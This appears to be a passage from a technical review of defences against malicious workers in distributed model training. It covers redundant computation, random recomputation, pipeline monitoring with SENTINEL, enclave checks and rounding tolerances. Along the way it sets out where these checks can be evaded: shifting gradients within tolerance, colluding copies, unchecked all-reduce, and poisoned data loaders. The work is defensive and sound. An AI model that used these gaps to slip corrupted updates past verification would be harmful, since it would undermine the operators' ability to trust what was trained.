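|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

(The text of the paper credits Bulyan with an improvement from 11% to 60% on CIFAR-100, but 60% is the median's result.)

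Some of this gain may come from lower noise rather than from voting. Each worker under DETOX used 96 images per step instead of 32, so the gradients that reached the robust rule were less noisy, which limited how far the attack could shift the result.

The method also depends on the attacker not choosing which groups its workers join. If the five Byzantine workers are assigned at random, they win the vote in an average of only 0.4 of the 15 groups, or about 3%. If the attacker can pair them up within groups, they win two groups, or 13%. This is more than their 11% share of the workers, so voting makes matters worse in this case.

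Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, designed an assignment for an attacker who knows who computes what and picks the most damaging workers to corrupt. Instead of forming separate groups, they spread the copies so that any two workers have at most one part of the batch in common. For 15 workers and three copies of each part, the largest share of the gradients that the attacker can corrupt is:

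| Byzantine workers | One copy only | Separate groups | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

ByzShield helps a great deal against two or three Byzantine workers but hardly at all against five, and against six it does worse than training without duplicating the computation.

### Checking at random

An operator does not have to check every gradient, since most attacks that hide in the noise need many steps to do harm. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) proposed checking only at randomly chosen steps. If the server checks with probability q, and a worker falsifies its gradient with probability p at each step, the chance that the worker escapes detection for t steps is at most

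(1 − qp)^t

The server uses extra computation only on the steps it checks. It requests the additional copies needed to identify the faulty worker only when the first copies disagree.

In the earlier illustration, 10 of 1,024 workers were corrupted at every step. Suppose the operator recomputes the gradient of one randomly chosen worker per step on a trusted machine, which adds about 0.1% to the computation. The chance of catching at least one corrupted worker passes 50% after 71 steps and 99% after about 470. After catching one, the operator could stop the run and inspect the rest.

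Gupta and Vaidya argue that a worker that stops cheating before anyone catches it does no lasting harm, because training converges to a good solution from any starting point. This argument is reasonable when the loss is simple and honest steps remain, but it is less reassuring for a backdoor or for errors in the last few steps of a run.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined random checks with centred clipping, which limits the damage until a check succeeds. Their system needs no central server:

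1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can reconstruct it.
2. Each worker publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to that answer.
3. The workers divide the gradient into slices, and each worker aggregates one slice with centred clipping.
4. A joint random draw, which no worker can predict or control, picks a few validators, who recompute other workers' gradients instead of their own next ones.
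5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others recompute the gradient and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

A further test catches workers that aggregate their slice incorrectly. Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of which began to attack at step 1,000. The validators usually exposed all seven within 150 steps. The model recovered from every attack with one validator per step, except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the total computation.

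They also pretrained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, seven of them malicious, and training recovered from the attacks they tried. They didn't test the "A Little Is Enough" attack because the attackers would have had to coordinate through an extra all-reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across real machines.

### Checking the stages of a pipeline

Random checks can come too late if an attack ruins training within a few steps. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for watching every message instead. It studies pipeline parallelism, where workers pass activations (the intermediate results for the current text) forward to the next stage of layers, and pass gradients with respect to those activations backward.

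In SENTINEL, trusted machines between the stages compare each message with a running average of earlier ones, using several measures of distance, and ban workers whose messages repeatedly stray too far. The machines do not recompute anything, so they check that a message is plausible given earlier ones without verifying that it is correct.

The main experiments trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on web text with 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, though only a quarter of those attacked at the same time. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The table gives the loss without SENTINEL and the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL caught:

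| Manipulation | Activations: loss | Activations: caught | Gradients: loss | Gradients: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values within the normal spread | 7.68 | 100% | 4.18 | 79% |
| All signs reversed | 4.11 | 100% | 3.89 | 0% |
| 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 100% | 3.98 | 0% |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 100% | 10.16 | 100% |
| Added random noise | 3.89 | 92% | 10.81 | 100% |

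The manipulation in the first row ruins training when applied to activations but does much less harm when applied to gradients. A likely reason is that replacing activations with random values removes the text content that later stages need, whereas random errors in gradients partly cancel. The last row shows the opposite pattern, so neither route is always more dangerous.

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that undetected attacks have little effect. The effect is small compared with a rise in loss to 7 or 10, but a loss of 3.98 instead of 3.82 means perplexity is about 17% higher, which a developer would care about.

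The first manipulation is inspired by "A Little Is Enough" but draws new random values each time, so it lacks the constant direction that makes the original attack's effect accumulate. In a separate test, attackers pushed steadily towards a fixed target, and SENTINEL caught all of them. That push was strong enough to raise the loss to 7.8 when unchecked, so the test does not show how SENTINEL would handle a much weaker one.

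SENTINEL also assumes that workers are honest in the first and last layers and during the first 1,000 steps. Its false alarms rose sharply when more than 60% of the malicious workers attacked together. SENTINEL does not check the all-reduce between copies of the same stage, so a worker could pass on correct activations and still falsify the gradient of its own parameters.

A verifier can also recompute only part of a pipeline. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and cannot inspect the result. The provider divides the work into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. The customer later picks random blocks to be recomputed in a secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner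 cannot tamper with. Because neighbouring blocks must match at their edges, no machine has to repeat the whole run or hold the whole model.

### Rounding leaves a smaller hiding place

Two honest machines may get slightly different results because computers round after each operation, which makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *TAO* that graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, so even repeated runs on the same processor can differ.

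Exact votes and hashes work only if honest results match to the last bit. An operator can arrange this by using identical hardware, with software that fixes the order of operations, but this slows training. Otherwise the check needs a tolerance, and an attacker can alter gradients within that tolerance without being detected.

Yao and colleagues studied how much rounding difference a check must tolerate when models produce outputs, rather than during training. Limits based on measured differences between four types of graphics processor were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits based on the worst possible rounding error. Attackers who knew the limits changed the output of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, in up to 2.4% of attempts under the worst-case limits and in none under the measured limits.

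Those experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, but training often uses 16-bit formats, which round much more coarsely. An attacker in a training run can also repeat a small change thousands of times, which a test of single outputs does not cover.

Even so, checking greatly limits how far corrupted workers can shift their gradients undetected. With an illustrative tolerance of 0.01σ per coordinate, the ten corrupted workers would have to reduce their shift from 1.5σ by a factor of 150. On a bowl-shaped loss, where lasting damage depends on the square of the bias, the damage would fall by a factor of more than 20,000. The operator could also add up each worker's differences from the recomputed values over time. Rounding errors should mostly cancel, while a steady bias would accumulate. Worker momentum helps a robust rule in the same way.

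### When the copies or the checker are compromised

A vote fails if most of the copies are wrong in the same way. Colluding workers can agree on a false answer in advance, and workers that run the same tampered driver will return the same wrong answer without coordinating. An operator can guard against the second case by recomputing gradients on a different kind of hardware with separately built software. But different hardware rounds differently, so the comparison needs a wider tolerance.

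These methods also make assumptions about the machines that do the checking. DRACO, DETOX and ByzShield all rely on a trustworthy server, and SENTINEL relies on trustworthy machines between the stages. Jin and colleagues rely on the secure enclave and exclude attacks on it. Gorbunov and colleagues trust no single machine, but they need more than half of the workers to be honest.

Recomputation confirms only that a gradient is correct for a given batch. An attacker who controls the data loader, which selects and delivers the training examples, can make honest workers compute correct gradients from altered data. A checker that uses the same loader will approve those gradients. The checker can instead fetch the examples separately and compare them with hashes recorded before training. This exposes tampering during delivery, but not examples that an attacker planted in the dataset before the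 operator recorded the hashes.
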